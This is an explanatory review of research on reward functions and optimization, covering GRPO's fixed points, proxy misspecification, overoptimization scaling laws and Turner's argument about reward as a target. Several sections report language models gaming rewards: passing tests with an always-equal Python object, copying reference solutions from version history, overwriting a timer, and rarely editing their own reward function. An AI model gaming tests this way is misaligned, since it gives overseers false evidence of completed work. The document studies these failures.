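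Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the policy at which GRPO stops changing. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a and b, each with probability 0.5 under the reference policy, and the penalty has weight λ = 1. Under the standard objective, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales. If the rewards are 1 for a and 0 for b, the probability of a is e/(e + 1), or 0.731. If the reward for b is instead 0.9, the probability of a is only 0.525.

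GRPO with groups of two gives the same result for both pairs of rewards, because it uses only the order of the rewards. Let q be the probability of a when training comes to rest. Answer a gains an advantage of 1 whenever the other response in the group is b, so its average advantage is 1 − q. The slope of GRPO's penalty is λ(1 − 0.5/q). At rest the two are equal:

1 − q = 1 − 0.5/q

so q² = 0.5 and q = 0.707. With very large groups, Vojnovic and Yun's formula gives 0.854, again for both pairs. The table adds their figure for a typical penalty weight in practice, 0.04, which was the default in a widely used training library.

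| Probability of answer a | λ = 1, rewards 1 and 0 | λ = 1, rewards 1 and 0.9 | λ = 0.04, rewards 1 and 0 | λ = 0.04, rewards 1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard objective | 0.731 | 0.525 | over 0.999 | 0.924 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.854 | 0.854 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

The differences vanish at both extremes. As λ approaches zero, all the methods choose *a* every time, which is the case that Davis and Recht had in mind. As λ becomes very large, all of them keep the probability of *a* at 0.5. In between, the gap depends on the rewards. With λ = 0.04, rewards of 1 and 0.999 lead to a probability of 0.506 under the standard objective and 0.980 under GRPO with groups of two. A designer who gives two answers close rewards because they are about equally good would therefore get a model that strongly prefers one of them under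 GRPO.

If the rewards are noisy, GRPO gets some information about their size. When a beats b in 60% of comparisons, the result with λ = 1 and groups of two is 0.55 instead of 0.707. How often a wins indicates how close the two answers are in reward, as it did for people who make random mistakes when comparing outcomes.

GRPO departs from the standard objective for two reasons. First, it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes their scale. Second, its penalty is based on an estimate of the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The estimate has the right average value, but its gradient is that of the reverse divergence, which swaps the roles of the two policies. Vojnovic and Yun say it is unclear whether GRPO's designers intended this.

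With groups of two, correcting only the penalty gives 0.731 for both pairs of rewards, which is right for rewards of 1 and 0 but wrong for 1 and 0.9. Removing the division as well restores the standard objective, except that the rewards are multiplied by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. Getting the standard objective therefore requires both changes and large groups.

### A penalty that loses its grip

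Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies GRPO with the correct KL penalty and right-or-wrong rewards. In this analysis, training proceeds in rounds, and each round finds the best policy given the success rate p from the previous one. If p_ref is the reference policy's success rate, the new success rate is

1 / (1 + [(1 − p_ref)/p_ref] · exp(−1/(λ√(p(1 − p)))))

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. With p_ref = 0.5 and λ = 1, the success rate goes from 0.5 to 0.881, 0.956 and 0.993, and on towards 1. The standard objective with the same penalty would stop at 0.731.

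This happens because the standard deviation falls as the model improves. It is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.1 at 99%, so dividing by it makes the rewards about five times larger relative to the penalty at 99% than at 50%. Vojnovic and Yun describe this as a smaller effective penalty weight. With λ = 5, the penalty is strong enough to stop the process, and the success rate settles at about 0.60, compared with 0.55 under the standard objective.

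The same calculation works for any h. With a correct KL penalty, training comes to rest where

log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p_ref/(1 − p_ref)) = h′(p)/λ

For p_ref = 0.5 and λ = 1, this gives 0.731 if h is p and about 0.78 if h is log p. If h is the arcsine, the right-hand side is always larger, so p rises towards 1. The three methods share an optimum without a penalty, but adding one gives them three different end points, even with a single prompt and a fully flexible model.

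Real training may stop long before it reaches any of these points. Both analyses also leave out the limit that GRPO, like PPO, places on each update. Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics with λ = 0.1, and its average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5% after one pass through the data. On some of the tracked prompts, the success rate quickly approached 1, while on others it went up and down, as the formula predicts for some settings. The rate hardly changed on prompts where the reference model never succeeded. The measured success rates moved closer to the predicted end points during training but did not reach them.

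## Does a flawed reward function mean something different to a stronger optimizer?

An optimizer that stops short of its end point can usually get closer with more training or a larger model. If the reward function is only a proxy for the task metric, getting closer can make the result worse by that metric. Similarly, a check in a C program that relies on undefined behavior can work for years until a better compiler deletes it.

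*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example from traffic control. A learned policy drives a car that must merge onto a highway among simulated human drivers. The designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp.

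Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and a twentieth is on the ramp. If it merges, it drives at 20 meters per second and the others drive at 25, so the average speed is 24.75 and the average 1,000-meter journey takes 40.5 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the others can drive at 28, and the average speed across all 20 cars rises to 26.6. But the twentieth car is still on the ramp when the run ends after 300 seconds, so the average journey takes at least 48.9 seconds.

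The proxy ranks stopping above merging whatever the size of the network. On the ranking view, the reward function was wrong from the start, and the error didn't show in small networks because they only found ways to merge. On the instruction view, it was a good instruction for a small network and a bad one for a large network, just as the bonus helped a two-step planner and trapped a three-step one. On the middle position, average speed and journey time are interchangeable for the class of optimizers that only find ways to merge, and the reward function should be labeled with the limits of that class. Under all three views, the events on the highway are the same, but the views differ on whether a designer who is happy with the small network has anything to fix.

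### Nine proxies and four kinds of capability

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies in four environments: traffic, the response to a simulated COVID epidemic, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They measured capability mainly by network size, which they varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. They also varied the number of training steps in Riverraid, how precisely the traffic policy could set its acceleration, and the share of the population that the COVID policy could test.

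With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as capability increased. In four of these cases it fell suddenly at a certain network size, because the policy switched to a different kind of behavior. In the COVID simulation, for example, the proxy left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before there were visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it would have been very unpopular.

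A designer could easily have missed the problem, because the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases and the drop was hard to predict from the trend at smaller sizes.

Greater capability did not always reduce the true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks shot less but survived much longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. Another Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. It was not among the five harmful proxies, yet the true reward eventually fell when the agent trained for longer. Even within one game, the effect of a stronger optimizer can therefore depend on how it was made stronger.

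### When a proxy can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can rule out such failures altogether. They call a proxy and a true reward function "hackable", relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. If there is no such pair, no optimizer can raise the proxy and lower the true reward, whatever path it takes through the set.

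In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between.

The proxy can rank a worse robot higher once robots can choose at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy reward is 1 for the first robot and 0.9 on average for the second, but their true rewards are 1 and 1.9.

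Skalse and colleagues proved that this always happens. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair is unhackable only if the two functions rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. The argument is simplest if the agent may toss a weighted coin at the start of a run and follow one of two policies throughout. Suppose the pair is unhackable and neither function is constant. Then some policy is best under both functions and another is worst under both. If the agent follows the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise, both returns rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum as λ goes from 0 to 1.

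Any other policy π therefore ties with one of these mixtures on the proxy, at λ = α, and with one on the true reward, at λ = β. If α is smaller than β, the mixture halfway between these two scores higher than π on the proxy and lower on the true reward, so the pair of reward functions is hackable after all. If α is larger, both comparisons reverse and the pair is again hackable. So α must equal β for every policy, and so the two functions rank all policies alike.

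The theorem also holds for policies that cannot remember the result of an earlier coin toss, and it still holds if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy. In effect, a proxy that can never mislead has to be the true reward function rewritten by shaping, scaling or redistribution over next states. Any finite set of policies allows some other unhackable pairs of reward functions. A real training run visits only finitely many policies, but the designer does not know in advance which ones.

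The definition is deliberately strict. Two reward functions count as a hackable pair if they disagree even slightly about which of two policies is better, including policies that nobody would ever train. Skalse and colleagues say future work should examine approximate safety and limited optimization. They also suggest that it may be better to treat learned reward functions as aids to learning a policy than as specifications to optimize, which is close to the instruction view.

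*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking only to the policies that training passes through. The proxy is the share of responses that an imperfect checker accepts, including some wrong ones. If acceptance rises from 40% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted responses rises from 5% to 20%, the share of all responses that are both accepted and correct rises from 38% to 48%. If acceptance then rises to 80% and half of the accepted responses are wrong, the accepted and correct share falls to 40%. Only the second stage counts as reward hacking, although the checker's errors become more common in both.

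### Two curves for one reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far two optimizers can push the same proxy before the true reward falls. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against the proxies, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning with PPO.

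They describe the true reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both formulas the true reward first rises and then falls, but the logarithm makes the second curve bend much more slowly. The table shows this for made-up coefficients, with α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. The KL divergence of best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of samples.

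| KL divergence | Samples needed for best-of-n | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | **1.25** | 1.04 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 55 | about 10²⁴ | out of reach | **1.48** |
| 200 | about 10⁸⁷ | out of reach | 0.99 |

With these coefficients, stopping at a KL divergence of 10 would be too late for best-of-n and much too early for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods. When they plotted the true reward against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, but reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak. The proxy ranks two policies with the same score equally, so the difference between the methods depends on which policy each optimizer tends to find.

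Gao and colleagues think the fall in true reward comes mostly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores when the extra length no longer helps. Random error in the proxy cannot account for the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response with a proxy score 4 above average then has an expected true reward 2 above average, and a higher proxy score still means a higher expected true reward.

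The comparisons used to train a reward model constrain its scores on familiar responses. Elsewhere, its scores depend on how the network happens to extrapolate, which seems to be the closest match to undefined behavior.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, which don't train a separate reward model. In its experiments, less capable models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length, so a weaker optimizer is not always safer.

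### What the data and the size of the model change

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and Qwen3 models as proxies. They wanted to know how far an optimizer can usefully go when the proxy comes from M comparisons. In a simplified model where the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they proved that the gain is at most

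σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this limit. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data allows only about 37% more gain.

Over that range of M, the measured peaks closely followed the square root of log M, both for best-of-n and for an idealized version of training with a KL penalty. Both procedures select or reweight responses that the starting model has already generated. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy, so the result does not show that PPO would follow the same curve. For optimizers that do follow it, the label that the middle position requires could read "a reward model from M comparisons, valid up to a KL divergence of about log(pM)."

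The effect of policy size is less clear. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and were surprised that both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) did find a difference in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, where they trained Qwen3 models to write stories. A 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasoned in writing before choosing between two stories, supplied the reward, and a 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the reference score. The two smallest policies' reference scores were still near their best when training ended at about step 460. The 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130, but the largest policy had the highest peak.

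When the judge was the same size but gave only a verdict, larger policies did better. The judge that reasoned was more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but policies trained with it usually did worse. Raychev and colleagues warn that their reference judge was trained on Reddit votes and also gave only verdicts, so it may favor policies trained with similar judges. A small check with another model was inconclusive.

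### Passing the tests without solving the task

Automated tests for computer programs are a common source of reward, and it is often possible to pass them without writing a working program. This Python class is an example:

```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

A test normally compares a program's output with the expected output. If the program returns an object of this class, the comparison is true whatever the expected output is.

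Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on tests that allowed this trick and two others. The pass rate on these tests rose to 86%. On a complete set of tests, it peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. In one example, the model solved a sorting problem without the trick at step 20 but used the trick from step 40. At first its written reasoning treated the trick as a correct solution. By step 140 the model was writing that the trick did not solve the problem but would still pass the tests.

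Not every flaw leads to this. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model learned to pad its answers with citations when the checker gave credit for them, and the gap between proxy and true reward widened from the first steps. Randomly flipped rewards only kept the true reward lower. Checkers that scored everything too low or slightly too high did no harm, as expected, since such an error resembles adding a constant.

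A "stronger" optimizer can be a model that is better at the real task or a procedure that searches harder for a high score, and the two can have opposite effects on the gap between score and real performance. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined the same features. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with more general knowledge did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller. Giving an agent more rounds of search did not remove the gap and in several settings widened it. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. Part of the gap is probably ordinary incompetence, since a program written in good faith would also fail the hidden tests if its features didn't work together.

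Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for confirmed cheating among agents that had passed benchmark tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, many agents found the reference solution in the project's version history. The share of passed tasks with confirmed cheating was:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
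|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The first two columns fit the pattern of Pan and colleagues, but the third does not. The models did not all run under the same conditions, and a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it and no longer be counted. Luo and colleagues checked the second problem for Anthropic's models. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had cheated on 67%, so the drop in cheating is mostly real. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also found no simple link between exploits and capability. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%, while Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of the tasks with no exploits.

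These benchmark scores were not training rewards for these runs, so they are indirect evidence about optimizers. But they suggest that a label such as "safe for models below a certain size" would be unreliable, because a model that can find an exploit may or may not use it.

### Must full optimization end in catastrophe?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing almost any fixed proxy will bring about a catastrophe. An agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, such as an untrained robot that falls over, is useless but harmless. An agent that knows the world perfectly and maximizes an arbitrary reward function may rearrange the world into something worthless. They count an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V, which lies somewhere between the values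 of these two outcomes.

Their theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) · D(V, ε)

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. ε is the average value of maximizing the best uninformed reward function, plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses that come up heads with probabilities V and ε.

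If V = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p is one in a billion, D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. That is half a gigabyte, or 4 billion yes-or-no judgments, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger figure by supposing that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent needs millions or billions of them because most will be unattainable. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which is an assumption of the theorem.

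The theorem also assumes that reward depends only on outcomes, that the agent knows its environment and maximizes the proxy exactly, and that the proxy never changes. The most questionable assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about another. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with the same reward. They argue that this helps little if the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, but leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

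They also prove a result in the other direction, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however few bits of information a proxy is allowed to contain, there is some proxy within that limit that beats the uninformed agent when optimized with a certain limited amount of pressure. A proxy can thus be useful to a restrained optimizer even if fully optimizing it would be disastrous.

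In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that proxies tend to fail but criticizes an influential argument for this conclusion, based on a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the proxy leaves out some of the features that matter. Because resources are limited, an agent that fully maximizes the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that true utility must eventually fall, given a mathematical condition called compactness.

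Neth objects that this follows only if the lowest possible level is low enough. In his example, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither x nor y can go below 0, and resources limit the agent to points where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing the proxy leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, where true utility is 4.25. That is a drop from 6 if the agent starts at x = y = 3, but a rise from 4 if it starts at x = y = 2, although the compactness condition holds in both cases. The condition also excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can clearly fail under those too.

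Neth instead assumes that, at the starting point, some omitted feature is above its minimum and every feasible state that minimizes this feature is worse than the starting state. Fully optimizing the proxy then makes things worse than they were. This seems to explain the highway example better, where the omitted feature was the journey of the car on the ramp. But the result covers only the end of the process, and Neth notes that it doesn't establish how soon the harm begins or whether the proxy does good along the way.

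### No list of undefined cases

The comparison with undefined behavior fails because a proxy reward specifies which outcome is better. When a compiler deletes an overflow check, the standard permits both the old result and the new one. But average speed is higher when the car stops on the ramp, so the reward function clearly favors stopping.

An optimizer also tends to find the proxy errors that raise the score, because it changes the policy to increase the score, whereas a better compiler has no tendency to cause overflows. An error that affects one in a million of the starting model's responses may be harmless at first but become common after training.

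A C programmer can look up whether signed overflow is undefined. Wang and colleagues' tool could search Debian for unstable code because both C and the dialect that programmers had in mind have definitions to compare. A similar search for disagreements between a proxy and a task metric would need a task metric that a computer can evaluate, and designers often use a proxy because they don't have one. A reward function also returns a number for every situation, without marking which ones its designer had in mind. The flawed tests, for example, gave a sorted list and an `AlwaysEqual` object the same passing score. Inverse reward design tries to supply the missing boundary by treating a written reward function as evidence about only the situations its designer had in mind.

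## Does the reward function fix what the trained system pursues?

Even if training reliably produces high-scoring behavior, it may not determine what the system does when the situation changes. In the corridor, "go right" and "go to the goal" earn the same return, so the reward function does not distinguish between them. If the designer moves the goal to the left-hand end, only "go to the goal" still works. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar case. A simulated mouse was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere.

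Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues more broadly that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal as their main goal. Turner also argues that a reward function is not a utility function, which measures how good each outcome is. In Turner's account, reward strengthens some of the computations inside a network, and which ones depends on what the network was doing at the time.

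### What reward does to a network

In a policy-gradient update, the network and the action it took determine the direction of the parameter change, and the return sets only its size and sign.

In Turner's example, a robot gets reward when a person presses a button, and the person presses it whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The computations active in the robot at that moment are about trash, so the resulting update strengthens them. If the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, it still has no motive to press the button unless earlier updates strengthened computations aimed at the button or at reward.

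Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who aim at genetic fitness. Turner uses this example to answer the objection that training selects for reward and so should produce agents that seek reward. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal.

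Some theorems guarantee convergence to the best policy, but they assume that the agent keeps trying every action. Turner points out that a real agent doing this would soon destroy itself. An agent that has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, might even avoid a blueberry worth 100 because it foresees that eating it would change what it looks for. Jacob Cannell replied in a comment that an agent able to foresee this would also foresee the higher reward and go for the blueberry.

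### How far the claim reaches

Turner's claim is stronger than the claim that designers must tune rewards to the learner. The two-step planner in the corridor needed an extra reward, but it uses the reward function every time it compares plans, so the reward is its goal by construction. A policy network trained with PPO normally has no access to the reward function when it acts. Turner claims that for such a network, even a reward function that produced an excellent agent does not show what the agent pursues.

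In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which do not plan with a model of the environment. He explicitly excludes AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a maximizer of reward. He allows that the first claim may depend on the algorithm, but says the second should hold for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates. He also wrote in the 2022 essay that he had not yet analyzed systems that start from a pretrained language model.

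### Objections from other researchers

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the main counterargument in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favor the first policy over time. He also doubted that people are good evidence on this question, since human brains seem to contain much more than a search for rewarded behavior.

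Turner's answer relies on exploration, because an agent does not receive updates from experiences it never has. Lukas Finnveden replied that this works only if reward and task completion almost always agree outside extreme cases such as seizing control of the reward. When people rate a model's responses, the two differ slightly everywhere, and the model can nearly always score slightly higher by considering what the rater will like. Steven Byrnes accepted this argument, all else being equal, but noted that other features of training, such as regularization, could still favor the policy that scores slightly lower.

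Byrnes agreed with much of the essay but found it too confident. He would have written that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward, since reinforcement learning covers too many algorithms for general statements. Richard Ngo proposed separating the target of the algorithm from the target of the policy it produces, and disliked the title because it suggests there is only one target. He also argued that designers can expect rewarding lies to produce less honest agents, even without a full theory of how rewards shape a network.

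Given Ngo's distinction, a reward function can rank policies, and an algorithm can find higher-ranked policies, without the resulting policy representing reward. Turner's first claim is therefore compatible with the ranking view of what a reward function means. The second claim contradicts that view, but the arguments for it are mostly about how reward works inside a network. They don't show that a designer is wrong to use a reward function to state which policies are better.

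### Whether reward hacking refutes the argument

By 2025, language models were often gaming the tests that determined their rewards, and many people took this as evidence against Turner's essay. Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming, such as writing the expected test outputs into a program, and reward optimization. A reward optimizer seeks reward for its own sake and would choose it over completing the task. The essay denied only that training produces reward optimizers, and Turner holds that nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming.

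Some cases are hard to classify. One agent, told to minimize a function's running time, overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This is specification gaming if the timer is an input to the reward function, and closer to reward optimization if the timer is part of the reward function itself.

Turner also cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to modify its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. The experiment dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about more capable models. Mentions of reward in a model's written reasoning aren't conclusive either, since the model may use the word loosely or want reward only as a means to something else.

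Turner's original argument was partly that an agent would learn to value other things before it had any concept of reward. But language models have learned that concept, and many stories about AI systems that seek reward, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner therefore now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously from standard training.

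### Good behavior from wrong rewards

If the reward function alone determined what a system learns, a wrong reward function should produce bad behavior. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this for offline learning, where agents learn from recorded data. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, on tasks that included simulated walking robots and robot arms.

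The table gives some of their results for two algorithms, ATAC and CQL, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. "Recorded" is the average score of the behavior in the data.

| Robot and source of the data | Algorithm | Recorded | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, one mediocre policy | ATAC | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Two-legged walker, one mediocre policy | ATAC | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
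| Two-legged walker, one mediocre policy | CQL | 62.0 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| One-legged hopper, many policies | ATAC | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert policies | ATAC | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, ATAC trained on negated rewards did better than ATAC trained on the true rewards, and about twice as well as the behavior it learned from.

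The explanation starts from the pessimism of offline algorithms, which treat anything outside their data as bad. Suppose every step earns −1 and γ = 0.99. Staying upright forever is then worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. An ordinary learner would let the robot fall at once to end the run and its penalties. But the researchers had removed the recorded falls from the data, so a fall leads somewhere the data do not cover. If a pessimistic learner values such places at −200, staying upright is the better choice. In the hopper data, the longest runs also have the highest scores, so a robot that stays up tends to move well too.

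Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained version of the stated problem, in which it maximizes the return under the rewards it receives while staying within the states and actions in the data. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the rewards hardly matter.

The cause therefore lies in the algorithm and the data together. The two walker rows use the same data, but CQL failed with wrong rewards and ATAC did not. But ATAC did much worse with wrong rewards on HalfCheetah, where every recorded run has the same length and staying within the data guarantees nothing. However, the researchers used true scores to choose some settings of most algorithms, separately for each type of reward, so a little information about the true reward reached the learner.

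A reward of zero everywhere ranks all policies equally, so on the ranking view we can't learn what the reward function means from ATAC's success with it. That success does show that a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the algorithm used the reward at all. Li and colleagues suggest running each algorithm with wrong rewards as a control. They also warn that if the data contain a social bias, changing the rewards may not remove it.

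### Random rewards and mathematics scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found something similar in language models that generate their own training data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and measured its accuracy on the standard MATH-500 test, which was 49.4% before training. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points. Rewarding only a particular wrong answer to each problem raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding responses by coin toss raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse with the random and wrong-answer rewards.

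The researchers traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its responses although it could not run the code. The model was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Under random rewards, the share of responses with code rose to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy for each type of response stayed the same, that shift would raise overall accuracy to about 59.5%, which would account for roughly half of the gain. The researchers mention that training may also have made the model repeat itself less.

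In a direct test of the habit, making models begin with a sentence about using Python raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Training that strengthens existing habits can therefore help one model and do nothing for another.

It is less clear why random rewards strengthen a habit at all. GRPO compares each response with the average for its group, so with random rewards the pushes for and against any response should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the limit on how far one update can move the policy. If the limit is 20%, a token (a word or part of a word) with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08 because probabilities stop at 1. Over many random updates, they argue, this favors what the model already tends to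 write. When they switched clipping off in three ways, random rewards no longer improved performance reliably, although some runs still improved by chance. The February 2026 revision of their paper presents clipping more firmly as the explanation.

### The dispute over the cause

A second explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct labels had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

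Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They bound the effect of clipping and conclude that this effect is too small to act as a learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the model's output less varied, which does not improve accuracy by itself. They also report that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, and contamination of Qwen's training data cannot explain those gains. They cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

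Some of the 21.4 points may also reflect a poor starting prompt. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved significantly when they added meaningless placeholder text to the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat what good prompting achieves without training before anyone claims that its reasoning improved.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives cleaner evidence about the role of the starting model. Two starting models changed by different amounts when trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. Training on sequences of random tokens also had sharply different results depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came first.

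The starting model is the best-supported cause in these studies, while the contributions of clipping and contaminated test data remain uncertain. None of the studies identifies the reward function as the cause, and a reward assigned by coin toss could hardly be the cause, since it gives every policy the same expected reward.

### Correct labels and a changed prompt

Training can produce unwanted behavior even when every training example is correct. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues had a language model attempt tasks under a system prompt that encouraged it to cheat, then discarded every response that cheated. They trained the model on the remaining responses, with the encouragement removed from the prompt. The trained model cheated more often than before.

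The researchers' explanation is that the written reasoning in these responses focused more on cheating than usual, even though the final answers were honest. The cause was therefore a part of the data that the labels did not assess. The experiment used supervised training on filtered responses, but the same thing could happen with a policy-gradient method if the reward checks only the final answer.

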